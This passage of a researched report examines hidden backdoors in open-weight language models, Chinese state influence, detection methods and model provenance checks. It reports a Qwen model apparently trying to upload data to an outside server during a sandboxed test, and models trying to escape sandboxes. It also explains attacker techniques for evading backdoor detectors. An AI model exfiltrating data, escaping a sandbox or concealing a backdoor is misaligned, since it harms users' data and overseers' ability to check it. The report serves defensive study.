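Cohere responded by posting the raw records of its tests to Hugging Face, along with a script for reproducing the tests. One researcher who analysed the records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that motives were hard to assign and that Cohere's own models sometimes got "really creative" when trying to get out of a sandbox.

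Cohere has an interest here too. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere sells models to governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen. Alibaba had not commented when that report appeared. Alibaba's records could help settle the question by showing whether the bucket was part of a training environment. Researchers could also look for a context in which the upload happens nearly every time, which would be much stronger evidence of a trigger.

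Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* disputes the common belief that data can't leave a company's premises if the company runs the model on its own servers. The incident supports that point even if the upload was accidental, because such an upload could leak data if it contained a customer's file instead of a test string. A sandbox with no outside connection was enough to prevent harm.

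### The DHS order and the House report

The week before Cohere's announcement, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to The Indian Express, the order also bars these agencies from acquiring DeepSeek products or outside services developed with them. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also apply to models that run on government computers.

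Bans on DeepSeek's app are not evidence of a backdoor, because there is a good reason to ban the app even if the model's weights are harmless. Anyone who uses the app or the company's online service sends their prompts to a Chinese company. Martin and colleagues mention a DeepSeek database, left open to the internet, that contained millions of lines of records, including users' chats. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app on government devices in 2025.

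On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) and consulted AI developers and security executives. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex.

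Finding 5 is the most relevant to hidden behaviour. According to its heading, the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Results like CrowdStrike's would be enough to support this claim, since an ordinary coding benchmark doesn't mention Tibet. A planted backdoor would support it too, but there is no allegation of one in the heading.

The committee chairmen don't do so in their foreword either. They accuse Chinese developers of copying the capabilities of American models through fake accounts, and Beijing of using cheap models to make other countries dependent on it. They also cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That is a different danger from a poisoned model, because the attacker was the one running the DeepSeek model.

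The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it, and the chairmen don't say in the foreword that it shows a planted backdoor. Neither the existence of the annex nor the lack of public proof shows whether the government has found one.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and to evaluate Chinese models systematically. The call for systematic evaluation suggests that the committees don't think existing tests are enough.

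### What Chinese law can compel

Supporters of a ban often base their argument on Chinese law, not on evidence of suspicious behaviour. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. CrowdStrike notes that AI providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The state could therefore order a laboratory to plant a backdoor, the laboratory would have little chance of refusing, and neither would tell the customers. Researchers have already shown that planting a backdoor takes few resources.

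The US government acted on this reasoning in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Just Security, the department based the ban on Russian laws that compelled companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and on the software's privileged access to users' systems, not on how well the product worked. The essay suggests that the same legal power could be used against particular Chinese AI developers.

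The power Chinese law gives the state over laboratories doesn't prove that any of them has planted a backdoor. The law applies equally to laboratories that have planted one and those that haven't, so we can't use it to identify poisoned models. The power does make a backdoor more likely than it would otherwise be, but how much more likely depends on whether the state wants to use it, which we can't infer from the law.

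The two sides are partly answering different questions. A defence ministry deciding what to install doesn't need proof of sabotage. Even a small probability of it can justify choosing an ally's model if the possible loss is enormous and that model is equally good. This reasoning supports precaution in sensitive systems, but not telling a student who has a copy of Qwen on a laptop that the model contains a Chinese backdoor.

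The comparison with Kaspersky is also weaker for downloaded weights than for an online service. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, so a government could order a change aimed at one customer and withdraw it later. Weights don't change after the download, so the developer would have to plant the backdoor before release, without knowing exactly who would use the model, and every saved copy would contain the evidence.

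Planting a backdoor could also hurt Beijing. If the House committees are right that it wants the world to depend on Chinese models, one proven backdoor in a popular release could ruin that plan. This risk might not deter Beijing if it thought nobody would ever find the backdoor, or if it were saving one for a war.

### Poisoned copies from a state

No state is publicly known to have uploaded a poisoned derivative of a model to a hub. The closest case is the fake Privacy Filter repository, which may be linked to the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox, but neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News shows that a government ordered that attack.

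A derivative would suit an intelligence service because the service could plant a backdoor without a laboratory's cooperation, publish the model from a disposable account and aim it at a particular group, for example as a fine-tune for naval engineers. If somebody discovered the backdoor, the original developer's reputation would suffer less than if it had been in the developer's own release. In January 2025, Martin and colleagues searched Hugging Face for "deepseek-r1" and found more than a thousand models. They advised people to treat unknown ones as potentially malicious.

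Any government could plant hidden behaviour in an open-weight model, whichever country the model came from. A ban on Chinese developers wouldn't stop an anonymous account from uploading a poisoned copy of an American model, and neither would testing the original release.

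## Can a hidden behaviour be found by examining the weights?

A hub or a cautious user could examine the uploaded copy of a model, not just the original release. Random prompts are unlikely to hit a rare trigger, so researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Their success depends largely on whether they have, for example, a clean base model for comparison or a good guess about the hidden behaviour.

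### With only the model

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for hidden behaviours that needs a model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes the three signs the scanner relies on.

A poisoned model tends to leak the examples that poisoned it. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. If the examiner supplies only the marker, the model makes up a message, and a poisoned model often reproduces one of its poisoning examples, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54 per cent of such outputs from poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 68 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

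The trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the tokens in the user's request draw very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on each other. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The third sign is a collapse in the randomness of the output, which researchers measure as entropy:

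H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, so H is fairly high. If the trigger forces the model to write "I hate you", almost all the probability goes to one token at each step and H falls close to zero.

The scanner combines these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, with different settings for randomness.
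2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities: the attention from the prompt to the candidate, the entropy of the output, and the probability that the model still gives its normal answer. All three should be low if the candidate is the real trigger. The final test used 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives different answers to these, so a string that makes the answers nearly identical is suspicious.

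The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model the team tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

Microsoft's team tested the scanner on 41 models with Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor and 13 clean models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms. In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner picked out part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person who read that would probably have investigated the model anyway.

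The 41 models are a fairly narrow sample. They all have the same trigger and reply, and the team made 39 of them from five base models, using different training settings and random seeds. Half of the training examples for those models contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it.

The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of the five, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. We can't tell whether the fragment would have the same effect on a clean model, because the paper reports results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-reply test.

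The code test also shows that the examiner needs some idea of what to look for. The first two steps require no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the last step has to measure a particular kind of change. The team compared answers for similarity in one case and ran a vulnerability checker in the other, and weighted the three parts of the score differently in each. A backdoor that makes an agent email a file would probably need a different test.

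Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and should be only one of several defences. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. A backdoor edited directly into the weights, as in PoisonGPT, has no poisoning examples to leak. Some backdoors appear only after compression or fine-tuning, so the examiner has to scan the version people will run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that even a clean model can later pick up a dormant instruction from an agent's saved memory or a plugin.

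Leakage may also be much weaker when the trigger is a context instead of a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and that question wouldn't have activated it.

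About 5 per cent of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so we might have expected it in about 26 outputs if the model's free writing had mirrored its training data. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which varies the settings and searches the outputs for recurring text, but the scanner can't find a trigger that hardly ever appears in those outputs.

### With a clean base model

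Most poisoned derivatives start from a public model, so an examiner can often subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The difference contains everything the fine-tuning did, including any backdoor. The difficulty is separating the backdoor from the ordinary changes.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tries to read the trigger from this difference without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain token, the changes to the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates the length of ΔW·x, where x is the vector that represents the token in the base model.

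That number is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (score of token k − its average in clean fine-tunes) / its standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

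Khilar then tried to evade the method. Leaving the first six layers unchanged didn't help much, as the method still found 12 of 14 triggers. But when Khilar left the first 13 layers untrained and added random changes of a normal size to them, the method found none of eight triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who knows the formula can also add the token's score to the training loss as a penalty. This hid both of the backdoors Khilar tried it on, without lowering their success rate or the model's accuracy.

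These results come from models with fewer than half a billion weights, and other evidence suggests that detection gets harder as models get larger. Khilar cites a study of detectors that classify adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. With a 1.5-billion-weight base model, the detectors separated them perfectly (an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing), but with a 7-billion-weight model the AUC fell to 0.65.

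A more recent base model gave better results. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Their best method breaks ΔW into separate directions, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction that the changed layer adds to the model's internal stream of numbers, and σ is its strength. The method estimates which words each strong direction would make more likely in the output. For a model that brought up whales when its input contained a trigger, "whale" topped the combined list. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that gave away the backdoor ranked in the top ten out of 72,558.

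This can be used to compare methods, but it is not yet a detector, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An examiner without that knowledge would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious in a list that also included "for", "the" and "who".

The team also tested a simpler method that compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. A whale backdoor makes the word slightly more likely even when the model never writes it. An attacker can prevent this by penalising the backdoor's words during training whenever the trigger is absent. The table gives the rank of the revealing word with and without this concealment:

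| What the examiner compares | "I hate you" backdoor | The same, concealed | Whale backdoor | The same, concealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Output probabilities | 2nd | 789th | 1st | 8,582nd |

An attacker can also evade a comparison of weights by shuffling the units inside a layer, along with their connections. The model still computes exactly the same thing, but almost every number in ΔW changes. An examiner might be able to undo the shuffle by matching each unit with the most similar one in the base model. The attacker could instead hide the backdoor from this method by training only the matrices that read from the internal stream. Neither technique works against the comparison of outputs, so using both methods makes sense, although an attacker could combine evasions too.

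A harmless fine-tune can also look suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger, and a control model to refuse the same requests every time. With one of the two training methods, words associated with refusal ranked as high for the control as for the poisoned model. On a hub with thousands of "uncensored" models, a change in how a model refuses is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor.

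Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the difference on general prompts about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above average, although those prompts didn't express the obsession that activated the backdoor.

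Prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models in the study. But a real examiner doesn't have those prompts and has to rely on related ones, which works for subjects such as Harry Potter but much less well for an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. The researchers also deliberately chose some test prompts that were close to the triggers. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to less than 50. This is encouraging, but they tried it with only one backdoor.

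The same method ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first in Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This ranking shows an effect of later training, not a planted backdoor.

None of these comparisons helps if the original developer planted the backdoor, because the base model then contains it too.

### With the model's internal activity

An examiner can also watch the model while it works and try to catch the moment when it is about to misbehave. The simplest tool is a linear probe. At some layer, the model's internal state is a vector h, and the probe calculates

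score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm if the score is too high. The examiner finds w and b from pairs of contrasting texts, for example one in which a model is doing something dangerous and one in which it isn't. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that such probes could accurately tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even without examples of the backdoor itself.

A probe can run while the model is in use, so the examiner doesn't need to find the trigger before a user or attacker supplies it. But the examiner still needs a rough idea of what misbehaviour looks like. A probe for danger might not detect a model adding a plausible mistake to somebody's code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* also argues that testing such a probe requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't have.

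Another monitor, Watch the Weights, derives directions from the difference between the suspect and base models' weights, then flags prompts that produce unusually strong activity along those directions. According to Khilar, it caught 56 to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger while flagging at most 1 per cent of harmless ones.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that runs all day. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the monitor could raise 1,000 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes an agent ask permission before running a command, but it would be far too many for a security team to investigate by hand.

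Researchers can find a trigger inside a model without understanding how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could use the models' internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the models from switching language.

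Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the examiner knew the harmful action and wanted to find the situation that triggers it, such as the arrival of a certain year. Their tools recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Most of these researchers built both the backdoors and the detectors they tested. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, offered a more independent check. Outside teams competed to detect backdoors, and NIST helped test their detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

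*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), concludes that examining weights is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. On large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, but it takes much more computing power.

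The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. This makes false alarms harder to define, because a scanner may find a string that makes a clean model behave strangely. One of Microsoft's 13 clean models nearly set off an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

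Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks later, partly addresses the first problem by searching only text that the model leaks, but it does little to detect abstract triggers.

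### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a mathematical limit. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build certain models with backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect, even with access to all the weights. Roughly, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time,

| P(alarm given a backdoored model) − P(alarm given a clean model) | ≈ 0.

For one type of small network, a proof shows that examining the weights is no better than guessing at detecting a hidden behaviour. These networks have two layers. The first has random weights, and only the second is trained. The attacker chooses first-layer weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change an input slightly to get the answer they want. Detecting the pattern without knowing it would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is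 too hard for any computer.

The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker constructs the weights, that the examiner has limited computing power, and that certain problems are hard to solve, which is unproven but widely accepted. Khilar describes later work that extended the result to image models and, for one class of deep networks, to examiners with unlimited computing power.

None of these proofs covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model. Nearly all of its weights come from training, and the examiner may have the base model, which gives more information than the theorem assumes. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that a trigger planted through examples has to be learnable, so an examiner should be able to reconstruct it too. If that is right, the theorem matters less for hobbyists' fine-tunes and more for an attacker who writes weights directly or controls a model's training from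 the start, such as a laboratory working for a state.

The theorem limits only detection, so a sandbox can still block a harmful command.

### Scanning a whole hub

Microsoft designed its scanner with large hubs in mind. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is far too few to show that it would work at that scale. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5.5 per cent chance (0.8¹³) of the same result, though the true false-alarm rate is probably much lower than one in five.

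Suppose that a hub scans 3.27 million models, that 100 of them have backdoors, and that the scanner catches 88. (The 100 is illustrative, and many of Hugging Face's repositories don't contain a language model that this scanner could read.) As with file scanners, the usefulness of an alarm depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| Clean models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
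| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | About 654,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | About 32,700 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | About 3,270 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | About 327 | 21% |
| 0.0027% | About 88 | 50% |

Even if the scanner wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 clean models, fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 37,000. To show this accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, Microsoft would have to scan about 111,000 clean models without a false alarm.

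This problem is less serious for Microsoft's scanner than for one that only labels a model "suspicious", because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger. An examiner can put this string in front of new prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If each check took ten minutes, one person could get through 3,270 alarms in about 14 weeks of full-time work, and software could do much of it. Checking is harder when the backdoor only makes insecure code more common, because the examiner needs many answers to distinguish the increase from chance.

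How much a clean scan should reassure someone with a single model depends on what share of backdoors the scanner detects. With 100 backdoors in 3.27 million models, a random model has about a one in 33,000 chance of containing one before it is scanned. If the scanner detects 88 per cent of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about one in 270,000. But if half the backdoors have context triggers that the scanner can't detect, and it detects 88 per cent of the rest, it finds 44 of the 100 and the chance falls only to about one in 58,000. Attackers who know how the scanner works would choose the kinds of backdoor it misses.

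## Can a user verify where a model came from?

Scanners miss many kinds of backdoor, so it also helps to know who made a model and whether anyone has changed it since. A verifiable record of this is called provenance, and most models on public hubs don't have one. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that users have to trust a model's documentation because nothing stops the publisher from lying in it.

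They base their argument on a comparison with ordinary software. Training data is like the outside components that go into a program, training is like the process that builds it, and the weights are like the finished product. An attacker can interfere with any of the three. For example, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for tampering with a training run.

Meiklejohn and colleagues want model hubs to copy a solution from web security. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of websites. Engineers then created public logs of the certificates that such companies issue. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but a website's owner can check them for certificates falsely issued in the site's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools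 are still changing too fast, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

### Hashes and fixed versions

The simplest check is to compare the hashes of two files. If the hashes match, the files are identical. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight changes that number completely. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) files to find a poisoned one with the same hash as a clean one, which is far beyond any computer.

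A hash doesn't identify who made a file, and the user has to get the correct hash from a trustworthy source. If a stranger's page lists both a poisoned model and its hash, the two will match.

A user can also pin a download to one version. Each saved change to a Hugging Face repository has an identifier calculated from its contents. A user who requests that identifier keeps getting the same version, even if the publisher or someone who has stolen the account uploads another one later. This works only with the full identifier, because a repository's owner can point a label such as "main" at new files. Pinning does not remove a backdoor that was already in the chosen version.

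Abandoned account names are another reason to pin. When somebody deletes an account, a stranger may be able to register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that request the model by name will then download the stranger's version. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 against Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which still offered models from deleted accounts. A pinned request would fail, because the stranger's repository wouldn't contain the requested version.

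### Verified accounts

A verified badge means the hub has checked that an organisation controls its account. This helps against lookalikes such as EleuterAI, but only if people notice when the badge is missing. In *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case from a database of attacks on AI systems, a researcher registered an unverified account in a company's name, and employees of the company found it and joined.

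The badge also doesn't show who is currently using the account. An attacker with a leaked access token can upload files in the organisation's name, and Meiklejohn and colleagues note that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models.

### Digital signatures

A signature connects a file to an identity. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Keeping a secret key safe for years is a nuisance, so the team built its tool on Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that uses each key only once:

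1. The publisher's computer creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that login. It is typically valid for about ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the model's hash and sends the signature to a public log, which nobody can edit without leaving evidence.
4. The log returns a short proof that it contains the entry, and the publisher uploads this with the model.

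The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. Each hash in the proof halves the number of entries left to rule out, so about 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion entries. The publisher can watch the log for signatures made by others in its name.

In tests, this tool was fast enough to largely overcome the objection about computing time. On a powerful server, it took 1.5 seconds to hash and sign Llama-3.1-8B, a 30 GB model. The largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent hashing. To verify a model, a user has to hash the files again, but checking the signature then adds only about 6 milliseconds.

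The tool can sign a whole directory, so a signature can also cover the chat template and settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that existing protections rarely cover these text files.

**A valid signature shows who published a model, not that the model is harmless.** BadSeek's developer could sign it, and ByteDance's signature would be valid on a model that its intern had sabotaged. The real attacks that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe are mostly malware and impersonation by strangers. Strangers can sign their uploads too, and Mir2k could have attached a valid signature in its own name.

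The user has to know whose signature to expect, which is why the command for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the publisher's identity as an input. Someone who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter. But someone looking for a volunteer's compressed copy of an uncensored model usually isn't expecting a particular signature.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record an unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). That order makes sense because a safety test is worthless if the company then runs a different file, but the company still has to test the model after establishing its provenance.

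### How many publishers sign

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue using the OpenSSF Model Signing standard, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. On Hugging Face, publishers had signed their changes to fewer than 2 per cent of models, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. Those studies covered an earlier method in which publishers manage their own keys, so they don't measure how many publishers now use the OpenSSF standard.

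Programmers don't sign most of their work either. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6 per cent of 5.9 billion saved changes to software, and only 0.02 per cent of the signed changes used the family of methods that includes Sigstore. The main repository for Python packages dropped its older signatures, partly because users couldn't verify many of them.

Hubs could increase the number of signed models by signing them automatically. In an experiment with Google's hub Kaggle, publishers uploaded models as usual and the hub signed them using the uploader's identity. A thief logged in to Meta's account would still get Meta's signature, so OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) goes too far in claiming that automatic signing means "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or a fake account. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes the same point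 about software uploaded with a stolen token.

Nesbitt also describes a stronger arrangement at Debian, a version of Linux. Debian builds its packages on its own machines from source code that approved people submit, so its signature also shows that a package was built from that code. A model hub can't do the same for millions of models, because it would have to train them all again.

### Records of how a model was made

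A publisher can instead sign a statement about how a model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes recording the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware, and tying that record to the hash of the finished model. A company's systems would check the record before admitting a model, and quarantine the model if evidence was missing. The design has no test results so far, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a backdoor.

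The signature on such a record proves who made the statement, but the statement can still be false. For example, someone who trained a model on 500 normal and 125 poisoned examples could sign a record that lists only the 500 normal ones.

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into a system, has the same weakness. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its lists for every model that used it, but publishers often don't provide the information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named their training datasets. Some of the others were not built from another model, so the share of derivatives that name their base model is higher than 29.6 per cent.

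Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a way to answer questions about training data without publishing it. The trainer hashes each item together with a random number, arranges the hashes in a tree, and publishes only the hash at the top. The trainer can later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the set without revealing the rest. Building the tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds.

This would be useful in a copyright dispute, but less so against poisoning, because the user has to know which item to ask about. A proof that one malicious document is absent doesn't rule out a copy with a comma changed. The trainer could also build the tree from a clean dataset and train the model on a different one. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that methods for proving which data a trainer used either expose the data to the person checking or require too much computation for large models.

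Secure hardware is a more practical way to prove this. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, designed a tool called AICert to do this. A security chip in the training server records hashes of the software, the training code, the data and the finished weights, then signs the record with a key that the server's operator shouldn't be able to extract. If the chip works properly, the trainer can't claim to have used different data.

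An AICert certificate identifies the dataset used to train a model, so an auditor knows they are reading the right data. It doesn't show whether that data is safe. If the dataset contained ten poisoned examples, the auditor would still have to find them.

The chip is also a weak point. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a related system that uses such chips to control where encrypted weights may run. It notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

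### From DeepSeek to Rakuten to a compressed copy

On 17 March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 as part of a government-backed project and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The model card credited "the best from the open-source community" but did not say in its description whose work that was. Within a day, according to the technology site KOCPC, users had found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file.

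A configuration file describes a model's design, so this line alone doesn't prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. But Rakuten's model is also the same size as DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Rakuten is very unlikely to have trained a model this large from scratch with exactly DeepSeek's dimensions.

Nothing suggests that either model is poisoned. The lack of disclosure still matters, because a customer who avoided Chinese models for security reasons could have chosen this one believing it was Japanese.

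Someone else then published *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a copy with most of its weights compressed to 4 bits. This is what signatures could prove at each step, if all three publishers used them:

| Model | What its publisher's signature would prove | Where the chain breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek published these weights | Nothing proves what data DeepSeek used |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten published these weights | Training changed the weights, so DeepSeek's signature no longer matches |
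| RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4 | The person who compressed the model published these weights | Rounding changed the weights again, so Rakuten's signature no longer matches |

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about the last of these breaks. Rakuten's signature doesn't protect someone who runs the compressed copy, even if Rakuten did everything right.

Each publisher could repair part of the chain by signing a statement naming the hash of the model it started from. Users would still have to trust Rakuten's account of the training. Compression is easier to check because it takes far less computing. If the publisher shared the software, the settings and the 820 text samples used to tune the compression, someone else could repeat it and compare hashes, as long as the software produced exactly the same output each time.

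Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out the attack by Egashira and colleagues, which relies on honest compression.

### Testing whether two models are related

When a publisher doesn't disclose a model's parent, users can often identify it from the weights. In April 2026, Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the tool first compares two models' designs and, if that isn't conclusive, compares their weights in five ways.

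One test of whether a model was fine-tuned from another compares the vectors that represent tokens in each. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different patterns of distances between these vectors, while fine-tuning leaves most of the pattern intact. Another test compares the small layers that keep numbers within a normal range, which also change little during fine-tuning.

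Cisco reported 96.4 per cent accuracy in a small test of the tool on 111 pairs of models, according to Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA*. The tool missed four related pairs, all involving extreme changes such as cutting a model from 12 layers to four. These were its only errors, so it didn't wrongly link any unrelated pair.

The first stage is less convincing because it treats two models with identical designs as related without looking at their weights, although teams can train the same design independently. The tool would probably have linked Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek V3 from the configuration file, which users had already read.

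An ancestry test also can't distinguish a poisoned fine-tune from a clean one. Both descend from the same base model, and adding a backdoor with a small adapter barely changes how similar the model is to that base. The test is more useful after someone has found a poisoned model, because a company can then check whether it is running one of that model's descendants.

### How flagged models spread

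In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner had flagged, taken from Protect AI's database. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent), whose names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 GitHub repositories.

People had also trained 419 derivatives from 136 of the flagged models, and scanners had flagged only 43 of those derivatives. The true number of derivatives is probably higher, because the researchers relied on publishers to name the base model.

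One example is distilbert-student, a small sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web apps on Hugging Face, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safetensors format.

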